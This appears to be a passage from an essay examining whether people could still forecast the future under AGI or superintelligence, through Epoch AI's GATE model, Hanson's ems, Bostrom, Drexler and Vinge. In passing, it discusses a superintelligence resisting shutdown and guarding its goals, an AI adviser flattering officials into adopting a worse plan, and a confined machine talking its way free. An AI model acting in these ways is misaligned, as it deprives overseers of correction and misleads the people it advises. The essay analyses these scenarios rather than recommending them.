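| Input | What it controls |
|---|---|
| Computing needed for full automation, and the gap between the first tasks and the last | How late and how suddenly AI takes over work |
| Returns to hardware and software research, and the limits on efficiency | How fast a given budget buys better AI |
| The cost of expanding quickly | How soon companies can build more chips and data centres |
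| How easily one task can substitute for another | How much the remaining human work holds back output |
| Where displaced workers go | Whether all of them move to other tasks or all of them stop working |

For each set of inputs, the model calculates paths for world output, consumption and investment. It also gives the share of tasks automated, the size of the largest training run, and the split of computing between training and running AI models. Users can add a tax on hardware or a cap on training runs and compare the results.

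The substitution setting shows how much can depend on one assumption. Economists often combine two kinds of work with a formula that, for 90% of tasks growing x-fold and 10% staying the same, gives

output = (0.9·x^ρ + 0.1)^(1/ρ)

where ρ measures how well one kind of work can replace the other. The table sets x at 100.

| ρ | Output (before = 1) | Ceiling if x grows forever |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
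| −1 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0 (where the formula becomes x^0.9) | 63 | None |
| 1 | 90 | None |

At −1 the formula is Amdahl's law and gives the same result as for the research project. At −5 more of one kind of work is nearly useless without more of the other, as with cars and drivers. Depending on this setting, the same machines can therefore raise output by 60% or ninetyfold. Epoch AI's researchers acknowledge that they use a single fixed value, while the real relationship between human and machine work is probably more complicated and will change over time.

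GATE calculates what would follow if its inputs were right, and Epoch AI's researchers call several of the most important inputs highly uncertain. Its presets use the median, 5th and 95th percentile of published estimates, but running the model on median values does not produce a forecast of the median outcome. To get a forecast, somebody would have to assign probabilities to combinations of inputs and to the possibility that the model's structure is wrong.

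A smooth curve from GATE is even weaker evidence about whether people could foresee the world it describes, because the standard version of the model assumes that they can. Epoch AI's researchers solve it as if one benevolent planner, who knows the entire future, chose all investment. An optional setting removes this knowledge, so the planner assigns probabilities to several possible relationships between computing and automation and discards those that events rule out. Investment then tends to be lower or later, because the planner risks building data centres for automation that never arrives.

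AI in GATE improves chips and AI software but does not speed up research in the rest of the economy. The researchers left out this feedback loop partly because, they explain, it would produce hyperbolic growth in many settings, like that of the growth equation with a positive *a*. Consumption would then be unlimited, which the model could not easily handle. They warn that the omission may make the model's estimates too conservative. Leaving out the supply of training data may have the opposite effect. The model also has no wages, prices or interest rates, which workers and banks would probably ask about first.

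Conditional results can still help people prepare. Sarma and colleagues compare them to the contingencies that defence planners study. If an invasion is plausible and would matter, planners develop a response without first agreeing on how likely it is.

### The Age of Em

Narayanan and Kapoor describe a world that changes slowly, while Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes one that changes extremely fast but is run by familiar kinds of minds. Hanson had suggested in 1998 that forecasters study many kinds of possible minds, and the book examines one in detail, the "em", which is a working software copy of a particular person's brain. Hanson assumes that sometime in the next century or so, engineers will be able to scan brains finely enough and simulate them cheaply enough to make ems, before anybody builds equally capable AI another way.

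An em of a good lawyer could do whatever that lawyer could do at a desk, so ems would count as AGI under most machine-centred definitions. Because ems would have human motives and weaknesses, Hanson could use standard economics and findings from psychology and sociology to work out what changes when workers can be copied.

Wages change most, because an employer who wants another lawyer can pay for another copy, and competition drives an em's wage down to little more than the cost of the computer it runs on. Employers copy only the most productive people, and Hanson expects most ems to descend from a few hundred humans, with the copies of each forming a clan. A typical em runs about a thousand times faster than a human brain. Ems crowd into a few dense cities to avoid communication delays, and many copies exist only long enough to finish a single task. Ordinary humans can no longer earn a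 living by working, but those who own shares or land become rich, because the em economy doubles about every month.

Hanson expects this era to last only a year or two of ordinary time, and he makes little attempt to predict what will replace it. At one doubling a month, the economy would grow about 4,000-fold in one year and nearly 17-million-fold in two. A typical em would experience those two years as 2,000. The book would tell a human almost nothing about life ten years ahead, but an em might find it useful for most of its career, because ten years of an em's life would take less than four days on a human calendar.

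Fast change does not have to prevent foresight, at least about the general shape of a society. Hanson predicts low wages without predicting any particular invention. His forecast relies on competition and cheap copying, so it depends less on the pace of progress than a forecast of which machines will be on sale would. But it assumes that copying is allowed. A government that taxed copies heavily, or gave each em a right to a minimum income, would break the link between wages and the price of computers.

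*The Age of Em* describes what would happen if AGI first came from copying human brains. That now looks unlikely, because machine learning has produced the leading AI systems without anyone copying a brain. Hanson's prediction about wages might still hold, because it requires only workers that can be copied cheaply and employers who compete. It would therefore pass Yudkowsky's test of making sense to an AI with no human assumptions. Hanson's predictions about clans and em customs would fail the test, because they depend on ems being people. They don't help predict the behavior of a machine that learned to write like a person but may have quite different goals.

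### If AGI already exists

Some philosophers and company leaders say that AGI has already arrived. If they are right, the world has AGI and is still forecastable, because people can still score forecasts and some forecasters still do well, as Metaculus's professionals and the STOC committee did in 2026.

This evidence shows that foresight does not vanish as soon as a machine meets one of the easier definitions of AGI. That is consistent with Vinge's view, which tied the loss of foresight to minds greater than human. The evidence also covers only short periods, and nobody has yet scored a ten-year forecast made in a world with AGI. If AGI existed by February 2026, when Chen and his colleagues made their case in *Nature*, then no forecast made since its arrival can have run for more than about ten months.

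A forecast made before AGI can extend past its arrival. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published a year-by-year account of how AI might develop up to 2026. Collier (2026) reviewed it with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* and called the predictions "frighteningly accurate". Narayanan and Kapoor agree about the technology, but write in their guide that his predictions about social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, and Kokotajlo accepted this. He is one forecaster, and people went back to his essay partly because it had done well. Still, the essay is hard to reconcile with the claim that nothing about 2026 could be foreseen in 2021.

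The surveys of 2025 asked about totals such as employment and GDP, whereas Kokotajlo tried to predict how AI would change politics and public debate. This may explain why his record also seems to contradict the surveys, in which forecasters underestimated AI's abilities and were roughly right about society. A finance ministry could plan its budget quite well with forecasts of totals, but a school deciding what to do about AI companions would need the kind of forecast Kokotajlo attempted.

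These months also offer no evidence about strong AGI, which even "AI 2027" does not claim exists. In a November 2026 discussion with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, Kokotajlo put the chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at more than 50%, and Erdil put it at around 20% (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Even on his figures, a ten-year forecast that leaves out superintelligence has about a one in five chance of resting on a false assumption by the end of 2028.

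## Superintelligence without lost foresight, and lost foresight without AGI

A ten-year forecast that leaves out superintelligence can still hold after one appears, unless the machine changes the outcome in ways the forecaster had not allowed for. People could keep much of their foresight if they knew the machine's goals, used it only for separate, limited jobs, or could ask it what would happen next.

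### A superintelligence whose goal people know

If a government built a superintelligence to keep the country supplied with electricity, and the machine did so with familiar kinds of power stations and cables, ministers could plan on cheap, reliable power for decades even though nobody could predict the machine's designs. This assumes that the builders gave the machine the goal they intended and that the goal does not change.

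*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, even counting grains of sand. A machine's intelligence therefore reveals little about its aims, but Bostrom thinks people could still predict them in other ways. If the designers are competent, people can ask what goal they would want the machine to have. If engineers copied the machine from a human brain, it may have inherited that person's motives, though the copying or later enhancement could corrupt them. Even if people know nothing about the final goal, they can work out steps that would help with nearly any goal, such as staying in existence.

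Predictions of this last kind should become more reliable as machines become more intelligent, because a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognize which steps would help it. But these predictions may not be comforting. For example, the ministers might correctly foresee that their machine would resist being switched off.

Bostrom expects an agent to protect its final goal from change, because it is more likely to achieve the goal if it keeps it. But he allows that an agent might adopt promise-keeping as a new final goal so that others would trust it in a bargain, or drop a part of its goal that takes a lot of memory and rarely matters. If several superintelligences bargained with one another, an observer who knew all their original goals might therefore be wrong about their current ones.

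### Superintelligence as a set of services

Vinge was answering Eric Drexler when he described the prisoner who talks his way to freedom. Drexler thought people could confine superhuman machines, or bind them with rules, and still use their results. Vinge replied in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable than its unrestricted rivals, so competition would favour the dangerous machines.

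In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) describes an arrangement that doesn't depend on confining a machine. He calls it comprehensive AI services: a large collection of systems that each do a bounded job, which for some of them is developing new systems. A translation system, for example, might have superhuman knowledge of history, psychology and engineering but use it only to translate, because its developers have optimized it for quality and efficiency and any other activity would waste computing. If Drexler is right, restricting the system this way doesn't make it any worse at its job, which answers Vinge's point about competition.

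Larger jobs would combine several services. An engineer who wanted a bridge would describe it to one system, which would turn the description into a technical specification. Other systems would generate, simulate and score designs, and the engineer would choose one.

This arrangement would help forecasters in two ways. Engineers can train a system and then release a fixed version that learns nothing more, so testers can examine the same software that customers will use next year. People would also keep making the most important decisions. Drexler expects them to hand over tactical decisions, such as guiding missiles and trading shares, because speed matters. But he thinks leaders have little reason to hand over strategy, since a system that could make an excellent decision could instead offer them a list of excellent options. The course of events would then depend largely on what people wanted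 and ordered, which forecasters already have some practice in predicting.

Whether such a world contains a superintelligence depends on whether examiners test single services or the whole collection. No single service would qualify, but the collection might, because it could develop a new service for any task it could not yet do. In workshop slides titled *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, Drexler (2019) writes that automated service development "is general intelligence". The collection would still not meet the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, because it acts only on people's orders.

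Drexler also has a partial answer to Popper's argument that nobody can know today what people will discover tomorrow. He accepts that people cannot predict the content of future knowledge, but thinks they can predict its scope. Small successes and failures usually come before large ones, just as small aircraft crashed before large ones. Someone in 2019 could not have listed the faults of the AI systems of the 2030s, but could have expected developers to meet milder versions of them first. This warning is useful only if people have time to study one generation of systems before the next arrives.

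They might not have that time if, as Drexler expects, automated AI research speeds up without obvious limits while people guide it from outside instead of approving each step. Progress at that pace would reduce how far ahead people can foresee, even if every service did exactly what its customer ordered.

Someone might also ask the services to build a self-directed agent. Drexler grants that they could, and relies on superintelligent security services to contain it. He sees little reason to want such an agent, but an owner who wanted to make money by any available means could find one more useful than a list of services. The leading AI systems since 2019 have also been general-purpose models rather than collections of specialists, which counts against Drexler's account as a forecast, although companies still release them in fixed versions, as he expected.

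### Borrowed foresight

Suppose a health ministry asks a superintelligence every year how many hospital beds it will need in ten years, and the answers turn out to be nearly always right. No official can follow the calculation, but the ministry can still plan its hospitals better than ever, provided the machine answers honestly.

An adviser has a reason to manipulate people if its developers reward it for what happens after it gives advice. Suppose plan A is worth 100 to the ministry, and an honest description has a 50% chance of persuading officials to adopt it. Plan B is worth 80, but a flattering description has a 90% chance. If rejected plans are worth nothing, an adviser that maximizes expected results will recommend plan B, because 0.9 × 80 is 72 and 0.5 × 100 is 50. Drexler proposes optimizing advice for the value it would have if accepted. The adviser would then recommend plan A and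 gain nothing from flattery. But he warns that competition between developers may favour advice that people like over good advice.

If the machine predicts a shortage of beds, the ministry may add beds and prevent it. The ministry therefore needs conditional forecasts, such as how many beds it will lack if it builds nothing and how many if it builds two hospitals.

By the standard people already apply to weather forecasts, a superintelligence's forecasts would count as human foresight wherever people had good grounds for trusting them. Nobody could work through the equations behind tomorrow's weather forecast by hand before tomorrow came, yet it would be odd to claim that people cannot foresee rain. They know that the forecasts have a good record, and they act on them.

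Reasons to trust a forecast are easier to get for next month than for 2050. Until machines have a long forecasting record, people might have an accurate long-range forecast and no way to tell it from a bad one.

A superintelligence could not predict everything its more capable successors would do, just as a weaker chess player cannot predict every move of a stronger one. If each machine soon built a much more capable one, the first machine's forecasts might lose their value almost as quickly as people's had.

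Vinge's claim that the future would be opaque was about people without this kind of help. But if a ministry and its machine worked together closely enough to count as a superhuman team, one of Vinge's routes to the singularity, then the singularity would have happened and made the future easier to foresee.

### Many fast copies

Foresight could also fail even if no machine were wiser than a competent scientist. Suppose a company builds a machine at that level and runs a million copies, each working 20 times as fast as a person. Together they do 20 million person-years of work every year.

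Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has popularized a more extreme version, the "country of geniuses in a data center". Fortune (2026) reported in January that he thought AI of this kind might arrive within one to two years. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he asks readers to imagine 50 million people, all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. Those minds would be superintelligent or close to it, but their numbers and speed alone might be enough for humans to lose foresight.

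A million copies would not make progress a million times faster, because they would repeat one another's work and have to wait for experiments. In a passage quoted in *Dario Amodei on powerful AI* (2024), Amodei estimates that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten, which is about ten times faster. Ordinary scientists would presumably achieve less than his geniuses. But even if they made progress only five times faster, someone who can now forecast medical technology ten years ahead could see just two years ahead, assuming that the amount of progress limits the forecast.

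The copies could not fully restore the foresight that people had lost because of them. People could assign a thousand copies to forecasting, but each would forecast about as well as a person, and copies of one forecaster tend to make the same mistakes. The forecasting copies also could not know what the other copies had yet to discover.

It is debatable whether this world lacks a superintelligence. In a three-hour examination, one copy would give answers no better than a human scientist's, but it would finish in nine minutes. In September 1998 Vinge considered human minds copied into computers and sped up. He wrote that they would not become much greater "within themselves", but that "to the outside world, a form of superhumanity would exist". He would therefore probably have counted the million copies as weakly superhuman, even though none of them had an idea that a person could not have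 had.

### Greater minds without AGI

Vinge's routes through brains, networks and human-computer teams could produce superhuman minds without anyone building an artificial mind. He called this intelligence amplification and thought it was very likely much easier than AI, because the hardest problems in building a mind are already solved in people. His suggestions in 1993 included letting human-computer teams enter chess tournaments, writing software that would make a committee more effective than its members, and connecting animal embryos to computers while their brains were still forming. He thought the internet might bring about the singularity first.

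By 1998 Vinge ranked intelligence amplification third among his scenarios, tied with "Metaman", a very gradual takeoff. He credited the idea to Gregory Stock, whose book of that name describes humanity and its machines merging into a kind of global organism. Vinge recalled that an audience member at a 1982 conference had said this happened centuries ago.

The joke points to a real difficulty, because Vinge did not specify how capable something must be to count as superhuman. He wrote in 1993 that a person with a PhD and a good computer workstation could probably get the top score on any existing written intelligence test. If test scores were enough, superhuman teams already existed, and they had no obvious effect on anyone's ability to forecast. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) used a stricter standard, defining the singularity as the point when people "create (or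 become)" creatures that surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension.

The words "or become" make it harder to say whose foresight ends. Suppose surgeons could greatly improve the reasoning of anyone able to pay. The improved people might see further ahead than anyone before them, while their neighbours could no longer guess what they would do next. Knowing something about human motives would give the neighbours an advantage they would lack with a machine. One of Vinge's informal reviewers expected those motives to produce "a rather sinister elite". Vinge worried that people have evolved to treat competition as deadly, and thought a mind built from scratch might be kinder.

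### Nanotechnology, war and the confused public

Molecular nanotechnology would let people build a huge range of objects molecule by molecule. It is a test case for whether a sudden technological advance would be enough for a singularity without a greater-than-human mind. In Hanson's 1998 exchange, Bostrom and Vinge both denied that it would.

Bostrom and Vinge had different reasons. Bostrom expected very fast progress, but thought the change would still be too slow, because complex machines and medical instruments would be so hard to design that nanotechnology would need several years to take over most manufacturing. Most people would find that extremely fast for a change in how nearly everything is made. Vinge thought that tools and design problems would become too complex for people to manage, so progress would level off unless greater minds kept it going.

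Neither reason concerns foresight. If small groups could make advanced weapons in a garage, five-year political forecasts might become worthless. An epistemic definition, based only on what people can foresee, would then count nanotechnology as a singularity. If progress later levelled off, as Vinge expected, foresight might recover.

A nuclear war could ruin forecasts without any new technology. Vinge included one in his 2007 talk about futures without a singularity. According to the Long Now Foundation (2007), environmental stress drives nations back to nuclear confrontation in this scenario. One "bad afternoon" returns humanity to the Stone Age, and the species gradually dies out. In another scenario, civilization repeatedly falls and recovers. Vinge asked how deep the falls would be and how long they would last, and answered that "we know almost nothing about such cycles".

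Vinge was therefore willing to call a future non-singular even though he admitted he could say very little about it. Perhaps he thought this ignorance could be remedied. People have only one history of civilization to study, so they have no base rate for how often a ruined civilization recovers. Vinge compared this to judging the risks of a diet without a long-term health study of many people. He hoped that self-sufficient settlements in space would eventually provide hundreds or thousands of separate human histories to compare.

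More examples would not explain a superhuman mind to people in the same way, which is a reason to treat the two kinds of ignorance differently. But people can predict some things they do not understand, so the difference is not absolute.

Chislenko claimed that most people had already passed their horizon by 1998, and his claim did not depend on a war or a greater-than-human mind. He thought forecasters might still predict oil prices or population reasonably well, but that such figures no longer reflected how civilization was developing. He expected the future to keep looking about equally confusing to most people, whether it changed faster or slower.

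He offered no forecasting records to show that people had once seen further ahead, though on some questions they probably had. A farmer in 1300 could expect his grandchildren to work the same fields with much the same tools. A typist in 1960 who expected her granddaughter to use a typewriter would have been wrong, because the world was changing faster. But science and medicine let her foresee other things much better than the farmer could, including the next day's weather and her children's chances of surviving to adulthood.

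### What each definition would count

Vinge's definition and a purely epistemic one, such as Clemmensen's, give different results for most of these worlds.

| World | Would Vinge count it? | Would a purely epistemic definition count it? |
|---|---|---|
| A superintelligence pursues a known goal by means people expect | Yes | No |
| People order superintelligent services and make the main decisions | Unclear, because no single mind is in charge | Only if progress outruns forecasts |
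| A superintelligence gives people reliable forecasts | Yes | No, if borrowed foresight counts |
| Millions of fast human-level copies speed up research | As weak superhumanity | Yes |
| Some people greatly enhance their own minds | Yes | Perhaps for everyone else |
| Nanotechnology arrives without greater minds | No | Yes, while forecasts fail |
| A nuclear war destroys civilization | No | Yes |
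| Most people cannot follow social change in 1998 | No | Yes for them, if Chislenko was right |

The epistemic definition groups events that have little in common. Diplomats might prevent a war, and somebody who has lost track of technology can read about it, but neither would do much about a superintelligence. The definition also misses a superintelligence that takes control of the world and does exactly what forecasters said it would, which could be the most important event in human history. The definition's advantage is that researchers can test it by scoring forecasts, which shows who has lost foresight and on which questions.

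Vinge's definition picks out one kind of event with one kind of cause. But it makes "singularity" mean little more than the arrival of superintelligence, with enhanced people and networks counted as superintelligent too. Anyone who uses the word this way still needs a separate argument that foresight would end.

The horizon sense combines the two requirements, so it excludes the war, the confused public and the superintelligence that people can predict. It is the best of the three senses for testing Vinge's claim because it leaves open whether greater minds would have the effect he expected. But to apply it, people have to work out why their forecasts failed.

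In his 1998 reply to critics, Vinge imagined an arms race between two states that were each trying to build a military superintelligence and believed that whoever succeeded first would win for good. He feared that they would take enormous risks in the final hours. If one state launched its missiles the day before the other finished its machine, forecasts everywhere would fail because of a superintelligence that was never finished. Vinge's definition and the horizon sense exclude this case, but the epistemic definition includes it. Someone who mainly wants to know how long their plans will hold has good reason to prefer the epistemic definition here.
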